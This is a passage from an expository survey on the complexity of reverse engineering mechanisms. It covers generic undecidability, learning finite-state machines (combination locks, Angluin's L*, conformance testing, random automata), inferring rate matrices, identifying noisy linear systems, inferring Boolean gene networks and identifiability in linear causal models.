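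Such problems are artificial, but Myasnikov and Rybalov used amplification to obtain an example in algebra. The word problem for a semigroup is to decide whether a fixed list of replacement rules can turn one string of letters into another. They constructed semigroups that have a finite list of rules and a word problem that is undecidable on every generic set.

Some problems that nobody designed to be hard also stay undecidable for almost all inputs. *Generic undecidability of universal theories* (Rybalov, 2019) proves this for every undecidable universal theory, meaning the set of statements of the form "for all x, y and so on" that are true in a given mathematical structure. *On generic undecidability of Hilbert's tenth problem for polynomial trees* (Rybalov, 2019) shows the same for the problem of whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, if the polynomials are written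 as trees of additions and multiplications.

Myasnikov and Rybalov construct "absolutely undecidable" problems, which are undecidable on every set of inputs whose share doesn't tend to zero. One example is deciding whether a string is highly compressible, because an algorithm that is never wrong can answer for only a vanishing share of strings. Rybalov proves in *Generic amplification of recursively enumerable sets* (2018) that amplification can't produce problems of this type from any undecidable set.

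The compressibility problem is easier in practice than the term "absolutely undecidable" suggests. An algorithm that calls every string incompressible is right almost every time, so the problem is hard on almost all inputs only if the algorithm must never give a wrong answer.

### Black holes in group theory

The study of generic complexity began with problems that turned out to be much easier than their undecidability suggested. Gilman and colleagues recount that in the 1990s, people working on Magnus, a software package for group theory, noticed that simple strategies often solved problems that were difficult in theory.

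The word problem for a group is similar to the one for semigroups, except that every letter has an inverse that cancels it. The question is whether a given word equals the identity, the element represented by the empty word. In the group that William Boone constructed to show that this problem can be undecidable, certain words encode the steps of a universal Turing machine. Jockusch and Schupp explain that these words are so unusual that an algorithm can solve the problem in linear time on a strongly generic set. Group theorists call such a small region of very hard inputs a black hole.

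Algorithms often avoid the hard cases by checking a simpler property. Suppose every replacement rule in a semigroup leaves the number of c's unchanged. If two words contain different numbers of c's, the rules can't turn one into the other, however complicated they are. For two random words of 1,000 letters from a five-letter alphabet, comparing the counts settles about 98 per cent of cases.

*Generic complexity of word problem in some semigroups* (Rybalov, 2022) describes a more general result for semigroups that remain infinite after one adds rules that let letters change places and cancel. Two words that differ under the extra rules also differ without them. The word problem is generically decidable in these semigroups, and also in two classical examples by Tseitin and Makanin where it is undecidable in the worst case.

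The Post correspondence problem has an even simpler shortcut. Its input is a set of dominoes, each with one word on the top half and another on the bottom. The question is whether some row of dominoes, with repeats allowed, spells the same text along the top as along the bottom. The first domino in such a row must have one word that begins with the other, so Gilman and colleagues' method answers "no" if no domino meets this condition. With 20 dominoes and words of up to 20 letters from a two-letter alphabet, this settles more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. The method never answers "yes", so it can't settle any input that has a solution.

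It is not clear whether the word problem is this easy for every group. In 2010, Jockusch and Schupp wrote that nobody knew whether any group with finitely many generators had a word problem that was not generically solvable. If occasional errors are acceptable, the problem is easy for all such groups. In an infinite group, the share of words that equal the identity tends to zero, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right for nearly all words.

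Jockusch and Schupp also show how to create a black hole from any undecidable set. They use the same set A as before, but the answer is "yes" only for strings of n zeros where n is in A. Any string that contains a one gets the answer "no", so only one string of each length is hard, or about one in a million for strings of 20 bits. This problem is exactly as undecidable as the version that gives every n a fixed share of the strings, which no algorithm can solve for almost all inputs.

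Undecidability therefore does not by itself show whether a problem's hard instances are common or rare. This applies to Gurushankar and Grover's reverse engineering problem too.

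## Finite-state machines: worst cases and typical cases

Finite-state machines have finite memory, so every question in the last two sections is decidable for them, and the remaining issue is how much work the answers take. A finite-state machine has n internal states and receives one of k input symbols at a time. Theorists call a sequence of input symbols a word. A fixed table gives the next state for each pair of current state and symbol, and each state has a fixed output, such as a lamp that is on or off. The investigator sees the outputs but not the states, and has to recover the table. Theorists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, and they understand few other classes of mechanism as well, in either the worst case or the typical case.

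### Combination locks

Edward Moore described the worst case in 1956. His machine has n states arranged in a row, like the stages of opening a combination lock. In each state, one symbol leads to the next state and every other symbol leads back to the first. A lamp is on only in the last state, so lighting it takes n − 1 correct symbols in succession. With k input symbols, there are k^(n−1) sequences of that length, and an unlucky investigator has to try them all. For two input symbols and 31 states, that is 1,073,741,824 sequences, and each extra state doubles the number. Joining the trials into one long input hardly helps, because each further symbol completes at most one new sequence.

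As with the earlier lock of 20 switches, the difficulty here does not come from the number of candidates. The full table of any 31-state machine with two symbols and a lamp fits into 339 bits.

Randomised strategies don't avoid the problem. Ron and Rubinfeld note in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (1997) that every method of learning machines exactly takes exponential time on some lock, or exponential time on average if the method is randomised. Locks have long cover times, where a machine's cover time is the number of random inputs that gives at least an even chance of visiting every state from any starting state. Random inputs open the 31-state lock only about once every two billion symbols. Ron and Rubinfeld give an algorithm that learns any machine exactly in time polynomial in its cover time, without needing to restart the machine, and a second algorithm that handles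 noisy outputs.

A lock is hard to reverse engineer only under a strict standard of success. The model "the lamp never lights" is wrong about one 30-symbol word in a billion, so a lock is one of the easiest machines to learn under the "probably approximately correct" standard. But that model doesn't help someone looking for a hidden command.

### The smallest machine that fits a record

Gold and Angluin each showed in 1978 that it is NP-hard to find the machine with the fewest states that fits an existing record of words and outputs. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string is NP-complete* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) gives a short proof of this kind, adapted from one by Zhang. The proof is a reduction from graph colouring, the problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with at most K colours so that no line joins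 two points of the same colour.

The translation from a network to a record uses one input symbol for each point and one for each line. In the record, the lamp is on at the start, and every point's symbol turns it off. Each line's symbol then turns the lamp on after one of the line's two end points, but leaves it off after the other. The symbols for those two points must lead to different states, because the same next symbol has different results. The states that follow the point symbols act as colours, and a machine with K + 1 states fits the record exactly when K colours are enough. A triangle needs three colours, so the smallest machine for its record has four states.

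Dumitru and colleagues also prove that the problem stays NP-complete when the record is a single uninterrupted run with two input symbols and two outputs. They put a long string of zeros before each piece of the record. In any small enough machine, these zeros always lead back to the same state, so they act as a restart. The result applies when an investigator has one log from a device and cannot restart it, which they mention as a situation that arises in reverse engineering.

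Finding a machine close to the smallest in size is no easier in the worst case. Pitt and Warmuth proved in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (1993) that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a machine with fewer states than the square, the cube or any other fixed power of the smallest possible number. Describing the machine in another standard notation, such as a regular expression, doesn't remove this limit.

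One can also measure the excess against the size of the record, n. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2014) showed that finding a machine within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest is NP-hard for any ε above zero. A trivial method that just stores the data, giving every distinct beginning of a recorded word its own state, already comes within a factor of about n, so an efficient algorithm can do little better on the worst records.

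According to Pitt and Warmuth, Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin found a polynomial-time algorithm for complete records, meaning those that contain every word up to a given length. Angluin then showed that the problem is NP-hard again if even a small fixed fraction of those words is missing. Collecting a complete record also takes a lot of work. For the 31-state lock, the record would have to contain every word of up to 30 symbols, and there are over two billion of them.

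Pitt and Warmuth note that their theorem leaves open the possibility that an efficient algorithm could predict a machine's outputs well using a much larger model. Kearns and Valiant ruled this out, but only by assuming that certain codes are secure. All these proofs use records constructed to be difficult, so they don't show whether a record from an ordinary machine would be difficult too.

### Angluin's L* algorithm

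Learning the machine becomes much easier if the learner can choose the input words. Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) uses two kinds of query, which the lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* define. A membership query is an ordinary experiment in which the learner enters a word and sees the output. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete model to a "teacher", who either confirms it or supplies a counterexample, a word for which the model and the machine give different outputs.

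The example in *Learning with queries*, a set of lecture slides, is a four-state machine. It is equivalent to a box with two buttons, a and b, whose lamp is on whenever someone has pressed each button an even number of times (zero counts as even). L* keeps a table with a row for each sequence of presses and a column for each follow-up test, and treats sequences with identical rows as leading to the same state. One run goes as follows:

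1. The lamp is on at the start, off after a, off after b, on after aa and off after ab. A two-state model fits this. It has one "on" state and one "off" state, and in the "off" state only button a turns the lamp back on.
2. The teacher rejects the model with the counterexample bb, after which the lamp is on. The learner had treated a and b as leading to the same state, but a further press of a turns the lamp on after a and not after b. The learner adds the test "then press a" as a column, which gives a three-state model.
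3. The teacher rejects this model too. It predicts that the lamp is on after abb, when in fact it is off. The sequences b and ab had looked alike, but a further press of b turns the lamp on only after b. The learner adds the test "then press b".

The table now has four different rows, and the teacher confirms the model:

| Presses so far | Lamp now | After a further a | After a further b |
|---|---|---|---|
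| none | on | off | off |
| a | off | on | off |
| b | off | off | on |
| ab | off | off | off |

The whole run takes 27 different words and three equivalence queries.

Each rejected model leads to at least one new state, so a machine with n states needs at most n equivalence queries. The table starts with one row. Newly found states add at most n − 1 rows, and each of at most n − 1 counterexamples adds at most m, where m is the length of the longest counterexample. Each of these rows also has k extensions by one symbol, so the table has at most (k + 1)(n + m(n − 1)) rows. It has at most n columns, so L* needs at most n(k + 1)(n + m(n − 1)) membership queries. For the box with two buttons, this bound is 156. The blog post *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016) presents a later version of the algorithm that reduces the dependence on m to logarithmic.

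For the 31-state lock, the bound is about 87,000 words, far below the figure of a billion, because L* counts getting a counterexample from the teacher as one query. Every word the learner tries at first leaves the lamp off, so its first model is that the lamp never lights. Only a word that contains the combination can refute that model, and to supply one, the teacher must have already known the combination or found it through the billion trials.

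An investigator with a real device has no such teacher. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares equivalence queries with random sampling, the obvious substitute. Sampling gives an approximately correct model, but for the lock that model is again "the lamp never lights".

### Testing a model against the machine

Conformance testing is the substitute that aims at certainty. An engineer has a model and tests whether a sealed device behaves the same way. No finite set of tests can settle this without a limit on the number of states in the device, because the device could match the model on every test and differ only on a longer input sequence. So the tester assumes that if the model has n states, the device has at most n + e.

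M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently worked out a complete set of tests under this assumption in the 1970s. The tester starts with at most nk + 1 words that together reach every state of the model and make every possible move from each state. After each of these words, the tester enters every word of up to e symbols, and then each of a small set of words that tell the model's states apart. If the device gives the right outputs throughout, it is equivalent to the model.

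The box with two buttons needs nine words for the first stage and two for the last. If the box can't have more than four states, that makes 18 tests. Allowing for ten extra states takes 36,846 tests, and allowing for 30 takes about 39 billion.

Better tests can't remove this growth. A faulty device could contain e extra states that form a chain leading off from one of the normal states. Each extra state behaves like the normal state it replaces, except that the last one gives the wrong output. Any wrong input along the chain leads back to the normal states, so only one in k^e continuations reveals the fault. The amount of testing needed is therefore exponential in the number of unsuspected states, not in the size of the machine. Confirming an almost complete model takes little testing, provided that the investigator has some reason from outside the tests to believe that it is almost complete.

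The last stage of such a test amounts to finding out which state a machine is in when its table is known. *The effect of partiality and adaptivity on the complexity of FSM state identification problems* (Yenigun, Yevtushenko and colleagues, 2018) surveys this problem. A single fixed input word whose outputs reveal the starting state may not exist. Deciding whether one does is PSPACE-complete, and the shortest can be exponentially long. If the tester may choose each symbol based on the outputs so far, deciding whether a suitable strategy exists and finding one takes only polynomial time. Learning the state in which the machine ends up is easier still. If a machine with n states has no redundant states and can get from any state to any other, some word of at most about n² symbols always reveals the final state. This holds only if every input is possible in every state. Otherwise, deciding whether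 such a word exists is PSPACE-complete.

### Machines with random outputs

Locks are hard because almost all of their states look the same. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin had studied machines with random outputs instead, and Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1996) turned the idea into an efficient learning method in *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks*. In their model, an adversary chooses the whole transition table, but a fair coin toss decides each state's output. The learner can't experiment and only watches the outputs while random symbols go in.

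Their central theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the coin tosses, for any two states that behave differently, some word of at most 2 log₂(n²/δ) symbols tells them apart. For a machine with 1,000 states and a δ of one per cent, that is 53 symbols, compared with 998 in the worst case.

The proof follows the same word from two different states and compares the lamps at each step. Suppose each step brings at least one of the two walks to a state that neither has visited. The coin flip that set that state's lamp is independent of everything so far, so the step has an even chance of showing a difference.

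Most of the proof goes into ruling out that the two walks keep returning to the same states. If no assignment of lamps makes the two states as hard to tell apart as the theorem forbids, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, take such an assignment and the shortest word that tells the two states apart under it. Each symbol in that word must make a distinction between states that the rest of the word doesn't make, since otherwise the symbol could be left out. It follows that the first d symbols take the two walks through at least d + 1 different states between them. When fresh coin tosses set the lamps, this gives at least (d + 1)/2 independent chances to see a difference, and the probability that all of them fail is at most 2^(−(d+1)/2). There are fewer than n² pairs of states, so the probability that at least one pair fails is below n² times this, which is less than δ once d reaches 2 log₂(n²/δ).

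The learner can therefore recognise a state by its signature, the outputs that follow from it for every input word of up to d symbols. At each step, the learner either predicts the next output or answers "don't know". In the simpler version of the method, the machine restarts after each "don't know". When the learner has completed a signature, it checks whether it has seen that signature before. If it has, it merges the two states, and if not, it records a new one. Freund and colleagues prove that this learner never makes a wrong prediction, and that the expected number of "don't know" answers is at most of the order of (n⁵/δ²) log(n/δ).

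That is a polynomial, but a large one. For 1,000 states and a δ of one per cent, it comes to about 10^20, ignoring the constant factor. This is far smaller than the worst case, a 1,000-state lock with 2^999 (about 5 × 10^300) combinations. But if the method really needed 10^20 pieces of data, nobody could collect them.

The version without restarts uses words that reveal the machine's position if one particular pattern of outputs follows. It makes at most n2^ℓ wrong predictions, where ℓ is 2L + 4L²/(log₂ n − log₂ L − 2) and L is log₂(2n²/δ). For a fixed δ this bound grows faster than n^21, and for 1,000 states and a δ of one per cent it exceeds 2^1000. The theorem shows that the number of wrong predictions grows at most polynomially for large enough n, but its bound is too large to be a useful guarantee for a machine with 1,000 states.

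The theorem also concerns how many mistakes the learner makes, not how much of the machine it has found. If we keep the 31-state lock's transition table but give its states random lamps, random inputs still reach the last state only once in two billion symbols. In the meantime, the learner predicts almost perfectly without having seen that state. An investigator who could choose the inputs would do better, because they could now tell from the lamps whether each symbol was a step forward. So the transition table alone doesn't make the lock hard to open, and Freund and colleagues conclude more generally that the transition graph can't be the only source of the difficulty.

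They also show that the randomness can be weakened by letting an adversary bias each state's coin, as long as neither side becomes too unlikely. If the bias can be as much as nine to one, their bound rises from about n^5 to about n^27. The exponent grows without limit as the permitted bias approaches certainty. Locks are at that extreme, because all of their lamps but one are the same.

### Experiments and lower bounds for random machines

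Experiments suggest that these proven bounds are far too pessimistic. In his 1992 paper, *Random DFA's can be approximately learned from sparse uniform examples*, Kevin Lang tested one of Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithms on machines chosen partly or completely at random. The algorithm is guaranteed to work only with a complete record, but on random machines it usually closely approximated the machine from a small part of one.

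Lang and Barak Pearlmutter then organised a public competition, Abbadingo One, in 1997. The targets were random machines with roughly 64 to 512 states. Entrants received a list of binary words, each labelled accepted or rejected, and had to label more words with at least 99 per cent accuracy. Hugues Juillé and Rodney Price shared the win. Juillé solved a problem with 65 states from 1,521 training words, which the organisers had drawn from the 65,535 words of up to 15 symbols (about 2.3 per cent of them). Price solved one with 506 states from 60,000 words, about 1.4 per cent of the words of up to 21 symbols. His program made the mergers between states with the most evidence first. Several problems with sparser data remained unsolved when the competition closed.

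These are random instances of the problem that is NP-hard in the worst case, and programs on 1990s computers solved them at sizes too large to try every machine. But the words were short, only a little longer than it takes to reach every state. With 60,000 such words, a great many share the same beginnings, which allows a program to compare one state with another.

Random machines look hard again when the data is chosen differently. Angluin, Eisenstat and colleagues proved in *Lower Bounds on Learning Random Structures with Statistical Queries* (2010) that a polynomial number of statistical queries is not enough to predict a random machine's outputs even slightly better than guessing, if the distribution of input words can be arbitrary. Instead of individual examples, a statistical query returns an estimate of an average over them, such as how often accepted words contain a certain pattern.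 This is a serious limitation because many practical learning methods need only such averages, but it doesn't cover algorithms that compare individual words, as the Abbadingo winners did.

The theorem doesn't conflict with the one by Freund and colleagues, because the two theorems assume different access to the machine. In Freund's model, the inputs are random and the learner sees the lamp after every symbol. In the 2010 model, an adversary can choose the inputs and the learner sees only one label for each complete word. A word of 100 symbols therefore supplies about 100 observations of connected states in Freund's model, but only a single bit that depends on the whole path in the 2010 model.

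When Fish and Reyzin published *Open Problem* (2017), it was still unknown whether random machines can be learned efficiently from uniformly random words with only a final label. They knew of no algorithm faster than brute force and no proof that one can't exist, but they reduced the problem to a conjecture about how soon two random walks on a random machine meet. In *Learning a Random DFA from Uniform Strings and State Information*, Angluin and Chen had found an efficient method that uses only statistical queries, but their learner also receives information about the states that the machine passes through. Random machines are therefore easy to learn with some forms of access, but this is unproven for others, even when the machines are drawn from the same distribution.

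### Machines that engineers have learned

*Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software* (2015) reports what is probably the largest well-documented success on a real device, as opposed to a random machine. Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues used about 60 million queries to recover a model with 3,410 states and 77 input symbols from a component that controls the status of printers and copiers. They then built a second model directly from the software and confirmed that the two were equivalent.

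Most of their difficulty was with the equivalence query. The standard tools constructed models readily but could not find counterexamples to some of the wrong ones, and none of the existing test methods they tried was good enough. An adaptive method of identifying states worked, and it needed only about three tests per state on average. Complete conformance testing would have required far too many tests. The model has 262,570 transitions, and guarding against just two unsuspected states means following each transition with about 6,000 continuations. That makes 1.6 billion input sequences, before counting the tests that identify the states.

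Network protocols tend to be smaller. *Model Learning and Model Checking of SSH Implementations* (Fiterău-Broştean et al., 2017) applied the same approach to SSH, the protocol for secure remote login. Its model of the OpenSSH server had 31 states, the same number as the lock that requires a billion words.

An SSH server contains combination locks, since it rejects any message that isn't encrypted with the right key. The researchers never had to search for the key, because a program they placed between the learner and the server translated each abstract symbol, such as "send the password", into a correctly encrypted packet. A learner that had to compose the packets byte by byte would have run into the exponential worst case at the first encrypted message.

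## Fitting equations and networks to measurements

Scientists who fit a model to measurements can rarely reset the system they are studying, and their readings contain errors. They choose among families of equations or networks. For several of these families, theorists have proved that the work required grows exponentially with the size of the system in the worst case. For most of these, a known assumption removes the exponential growth.

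### Finding rates from snapshots

Some systems jump at random between d states, such as a molecule that switches between shapes. A table of rates, L, gives the chance per second of each jump, and the "master equation" dp/dt = Lp describes how the probability p of each state changes over time. An experimenter can't see the rates, but can start the system many times in each state and look at it one second later. This provides an estimate of a snapshot E, the table of chances of ending in each state from each starting state. The two tables are related by E = e^L, where e^L is the matrix exponential of L.

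Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010), in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, studied the reverse step, which is to decide whether any valid table of rates produces a given snapshot. A table is valid if no jump has a negative rate and the probabilities always add up to one. Some snapshots have no valid table. For example, if a lamp is always in the opposite state one second later, no constant rates can explain it, because under constant rates the chance of going from on to off and the chance of going from off to on never add up to more than one. Mathematicians had worked on this question, called the embedding problem, since 1937. Cubitt and colleagues proved that both it and the corresponding question in quantum mechanics are NP-hard.

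The difficulty comes from undoing the exponential, because a matrix can have infinitely many logarithms, just as a photograph of a clock hand doesn't show how many times it has gone round. Suppose three states form a ring. One system jumps only clockwise, about 7.26 times per second, and another jumps in both directions, about 3.63 times per second each way. If both start in the same state, they have the same probability of being in each state one second later.

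In a larger system, each independent oscillation adds another unknown number of turns. A system with 61 states can have 30 such oscillations. Even if each number of turns can only be zero or one, there are 2^30 candidate tables, which is over a billion. Computing any one of them is easy, but most may contain negative rates.

Cubitt and colleagues encode a known NP-hard puzzle in this search. The puzzle is to decide whether on/off variables, listed in groups of three, can be set so that exactly one variable in every group is on. They represent each variable as a number of extra turns, and design the snapshot so that the rates are all non-negative only if the numbers in each group add up to between ½ and 1½, which for whole numbers means exactly 1.

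These margins also mean that the problem stays hard when the measurements contain some error, and more precise data doesn't make it easier. With V variables and C groups, this holds for errors on the order of 1/(V(C + 2V)³), which is about one part in four million for 20 variables and 20 groups, ignoring a constant factor.

Cubitt and colleagues conclude that the problem is intractable however much data an experimenter collects. This is true for any schedule of equally spaced snapshots fixed in advance, because a fast enough system can complete its extra turns between them. But an experimenter who knows an upper limit on the system's speed and can choose when to look can avoid the difficulty. A snapshot at half a second, for example, can distinguish the clockwise system, which is back where it started with a probability of 33.0 per cent, from the two-way system, for which the probability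 is 33.6 per cent. If the first snapshot comes before half a period of the fastest possible oscillation has passed, only one logarithm qualifies, and checking it is easy. This requires more precise measurement, since the system changes little in a short time.

Fixing the number of states also removes the exponential. Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2009), in *The Complexity of Relating Quantum Channels to Master Equations*, give an algorithm whose running time is then polynomial in the precision. Their bound on the number of turns is still enormous, because it raises the precision to an exponent that can grow like 2 to the power d⁴. They remark that trying the first few logarithms is often enough in practice, and that nobody has explained why.

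But the number of states doubles with each on/off part, so with just ten parts a single snapshot already has over a million entries.

The proof shows only that some snapshots are hard, so Voss (2012) goes too far in *The Unbearable Hardness of Physics* by telling physicists that the result applies "regardless of dynamical details". Cubitt and colleagues observe that the dynamics people encounter seem much easier to analyse, and ask whether some physical principle excludes the hard cases. They leave the average-case complexity open. They do show that, for any given number of states, a random snapshot has a nonzero chance of having valid rates and a nonzero chance of having none. Either chance could still shrink towards zero as the number of states grows, in which case giving the same answer for every snapshot would nearly always be right.

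### Linear systems with worst-case noise

For some systems, the computation is manageable but the experiment takes too long. In a linear system with a finite impulse response, the output is a weighted sum of the last N inputs, as when a microphone picks up a voice and its echoes. Reverse engineering the system means finding these N weights, and a single pulse would reveal them all if there were no noise.

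Dahleh, Theodosopoulos and Tsitsiklis (1993), in *The sample complexity of worst-case identification of FIR linear systems*, assume nothing about the measurement errors except that each reading may be wrong by up to δ. The inputs must lie between −1 and 1. After an experiment, a range of weights still fits the record, and they measure its width by adding up the differences in all N weights. A long enough experiment guarantees a width of at most 2δ, and no experiment can guarantee less. The shortest experiment with this guarantee has between 2^(N−1) + N − 1 and 2^N + N − 1 inputs. They note that N is often 20 or 30 in practice, and for N = 30 the experiment takes more than 500 million inputs.

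The reason is much the same as for the combination lock. Suppose every weight is either δ/(N − 1) or −δ/(N − 1), in some pattern of signs. The output can exceed δ only when the signs of the last N inputs match the whole pattern or its exact opposite. At all other times, an error of at most δ can cancel the output and make the meter read zero. An experimenter who has seen only zeros can't tell the pattern from its opposite. The input therefore has to contain at least one member of each pair of opposite patterns of N signs, and there are 2^(N−1) such pairs.

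The required length grows more slowly if we accept a range c times as wide. It then grows roughly as 2^(N f(1/c)), where f(a) = 1 − H((1 − a)/2) and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Dahleh and colleagues call this equally disappointing because it is still exponential, but the exponent can be small. If c is 2, f is about 0.19, so the length doubles with every five or so extra weights, and for N = 30 the formula gives only about 50. If c is 10, it takes about 138 extra weights to double the length. The formula describes growth for large N and is only a rough guide at 30, but most of the 500 million inputs are evidently needed only to get the best possible guarantee.

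The exponential growth disappears when the noise is random. Suppose each error is +δ or −δ with equal probability, and the inputs are random too. The errors then average out, so after n inputs the estimate of each weight is typically wrong by about δ/√n, and the absolute errors in the N weights add up to about 0.8Nδ/√n. For 30 weights, about 600 inputs bring that total down to δ, and further inputs reduce it towards zero.

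Worst-case noise has to follow the output exactly, which thermal noise in an amplifier cannot do. But a digital meter that rounds every reading smaller than δ to zero makes exactly the errors in the proof.

In the linear case, an investigator can find weights that fit the record by solving linear inequalities, which takes polynomial time in the length of the record. Adding one nonlinear part can make the problem harder. A Lur'e system connects a linear system in a loop with a nonlinear element that has no memory, such as a valve whose flow levels off. Sznaier (2008) proves in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Set Membership Identification* that finding a Lur'e system that fits a record within given error bounds is NP-hard, even if the investigator already knows one of the two parts exactly. The computation needed grows with the number of data points and with the number of inputs or outputs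 of the nonlinear element.

One of the underlying proofs starts from the puzzle of whether you can make a list of whole numbers add up to zero by giving each one a plus or minus sign. The unknown signs become the heights of steps in the nonlinear element. All the proofs use non-invertible elements, such as squaring, which loses the sign of its input. In 2008 it was still unknown whether the problem is hard for invertible elements, such as one whose output always rises with its input. Sznaier calls the problem "generically" NP-hard, but the proofs concern only the worst case.

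### Gene networks with few regulators

Boolean networks, whose nodes are on or off, also serve as a simple model of gene regulation. Each node is a gene, and a rule sets its next state from the current states of certain genes, called its regulators. One observation consists of the state of all n genes and the state that follows. If a rule could depend on every gene, the problem would be the same as the box of switches, and the investigator would have to see all 2^n states.

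*Identification of genetic networks from a small number of gene expression patterns* (Akutsu, Miyano and Kuhara, 1999) proves that if each gene has at most a fixed number of regulators, the number of random observations needed to identify the network is proportional only to the logarithm of the number of genes. In the paper's simulations, about 100 observations were enough for a network of 100,000 genes with at most two regulators each.

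A counting argument explains how so few can be enough:

- There are about 5 billion ways to choose two regulators from 100,000 genes, and 16 possible rules for each pair. That makes about 80 billion candidate rules per gene.
- Any two different rules with at most two regulators disagree on at least a quarter of all states. A wrong rule therefore survives a random observation with a probability of at most 3/4, and survives m of them with a probability of at most (3/4)^m.
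- After 144 observations, the chance that any wrong rule survives for any of the 100,000 genes is below one per cent.

Doubling the number of genes adds only seven observations. Adding a regulator adds many more, because it doubles the number of settings the investigator has to see. By the same argument, 408 observations are enough for three regulators, but ten take about 850,000.

As the number of genes n grows, the computation needed to identify a network grows faster than the data needed. *Algorithms for Identifying Boolean Networks and Related Biological Networks* (Akutsu, Miyano and Kuhara, 2000) describes the simplest method, which tests every rule on every set of K possible regulators for each gene. This takes time proportional to n^(K+1) for each observation. With 100,000 genes, there are about 8 × 10^15 combinations of target gene, regulators and rule if each gene has two regulators,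 and 4 × 10^21 if each has three. The paper's faster methods still have K in the exponent of their running time, and the problem is NP-hard if K isn't fixed.

They also give a small example of having too little data. After six observations of six candidate regulators, three rules of the form "one gene on and another off" remain possible: gene 1 on and gene 4 off, gene 3 on and gene 4 off, or gene 3 on and gene 6 off. Choosing among them requires another observation or a reason to prefer one rule.

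Just (2007), in *Data requirements of reverse-engineering algorithms*, shows that without a reason to favor some networks over others, an algorithm can only guess the parts of a network that haven't been observed. Suppose every possible network of ten genes is equally likely, and an investigator has seen what follows 1,000 of the network's 1,024 states. The next states of the other 24 are still completely unknown, at ten bits each, so any algorithm that fits the data has a 1 in 2^240 chance of naming the right network. Useful estimates of data needs therefore have to start from a prior, a probability distribution that makes some networks more likely than others.

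Even when a gene has few regulators, an algorithm that ranks candidate rules badly can need exponentially many observations to find them. A method by Laubenbacher and Stigler, analysed by Just, writes each rule as a polynomial and returns the simplest one that fits the data under a chosen ordering of the terms. One type of ordering ranks the genes and treats any rule that uses only low-ranked genes, however complicated, as simpler than a rule that uses a higher-ranked one. Suppose a true regulator ranks above 50 irrelevant genes. The method can fit the data using only those 50, and so omits the regulator, until two observations agree on all 50 but have different outcomes. With random data, that takes on the order of 2^25, or 33 million, observations.

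With a random ranking, the expected number of observations grows exponentially with n, as Just proves. If a preliminary step uses the data to rank likely regulators first, the bound becomes 2^(2K) × 2K × ln n, up to a constant factor. If the ranking is ideal, the expected number doesn't depend on n.

Knowing more about the rules also helps. In a "nested canalyzing" rule, one regulator determines the outcome by itself when it is in one of its two states. When it is in the other state, the next regulator is considered in the same way, and so on. Biologists have proposed that most gene rules are of this kind. For ten regulators, assuming nested canalyzing rules lowers the factor in front of ln n in Just's bound from about 21 million to about 22,500.

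Delgado-Eckert (2007), in *Reverse engineering time discrete finite dynamical systems*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion because it doesn't assume that the number of regulators is known. If each gene has q levels and the ordering is random, the chance of finding the correct model falls as fast as r^(q^n) for some r below one, even with the best possible choice of data. This is partly because the random ordering doesn't favour rules with few regulators. An algorithm that tried one regulator, then two, and so on wouldn't need a limit on the number of regulators in advance, but without such a limit the investigator couldn't be sure that the first rule to fit was the right one.

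The log n result also assumes random states and exact readings. A cell that has settled into a cycle doesn't provide random states, and measurement errors can eliminate the correct rule. *On Learning Gene Regulatory Networks* warns that methods which ignore these errors may give unpredictable results. Looking instead for the rule with the fewest mismatches with the data takes polynomial time if the number of regulators is fixed.

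### Models that the data do not determine

Sometimes no amount of data or computation will identify the mechanism. In a probabilistic Boolean network, each gene's rule is chosen at random at every step. A gene that copies its regulator half the time and does the opposite the other half behaves exactly like a gene that is on or off with equal probability whatever its regulator does. Cheng, Mori and colleagues show in *Exact Identification of the Structure of a Probabilistic Boolean Network from Samples* that fairly small samples are still enough to identify reasonably wide classes of these networks.

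In linear causal models, this problem is easier to separate from the difficulty of computation. Each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an error term. Two error terms can be correlated, for example because of a hidden common cause. The investigator observes only the variances and covariances of the variables.

Suppose smoking has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.3 with lung damage, and some hidden cause may affect both. If the direct effect of smoking is b, the hidden cause accounts for the remaining 0.3 − b. Every value of b fits these measurements perfectly, so surveying more people can't show which value is correct.

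If the model also includes a cigarette tax that affects lung damage only through smoking and has nothing to do with the hidden cause, then b equals the tax's covariance with lung damage divided by its covariance with smoking. If these covariances are −0.1 and −0.5, b is 0.2. Statisticians call the tax an instrumental variable. The method fails only if the tax has no effect on smoking, because the formula then becomes zero divided by zero. The model is therefore "generically identifiable", meaning that the data determine its parameters except in a vanishingly small set of cases.

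For larger models, it can be hard to tell whether the data determine the parameters. Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues (2024), in *On the Complexity of Identification in Linear Structural Causal Models*, explain that fast methods based on instrumental variables give only correct answers but miss some parameters that the data determine. Earlier methods that missed none could take doubly exponential time. Their algorithm for generic identifiability uses polynomial memory, so it takes at most exponential time. They don't prove that deciding generic identifiability is hard.

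Given a model and one particular set of covariances that it can produce, it is hard to decide whether only one set of parameters produces them. Dörfler and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as deciding that a system of polynomial equations has no solution in real numbers. They take any such system and add a variable y that can only be 0 or 1. Setting y to 1 and every other variable to 0 always solves the new system. Setting y to 0 restores the original equations, so the new system has a second solution only if the original has one. They then translate the new system into a causal model.

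In these instances, one explanation that fits perfectly is known from the start and the hard part is proving that there is no other, whereas in the snapshot problem it is hard to find any valid explanation. The causal result also assumes exact covariances. With a finite sample, a tax that barely affects smoking is almost as useless as one that has no effect, because a small error in the denominator can change b greatly.

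In principle, intervening avoids the problem in the smoking example. If an experimenter could randomly assign how much people smoke, the hidden cause would no longer influence smoking, and b would equal the covariance of smoking with lung damage divided by the variance of smoking. Neuroscientists use the same approach when they stimulate a neuron instead of only recording from it.

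## Problems that are hard in the worst case and easy on random instances
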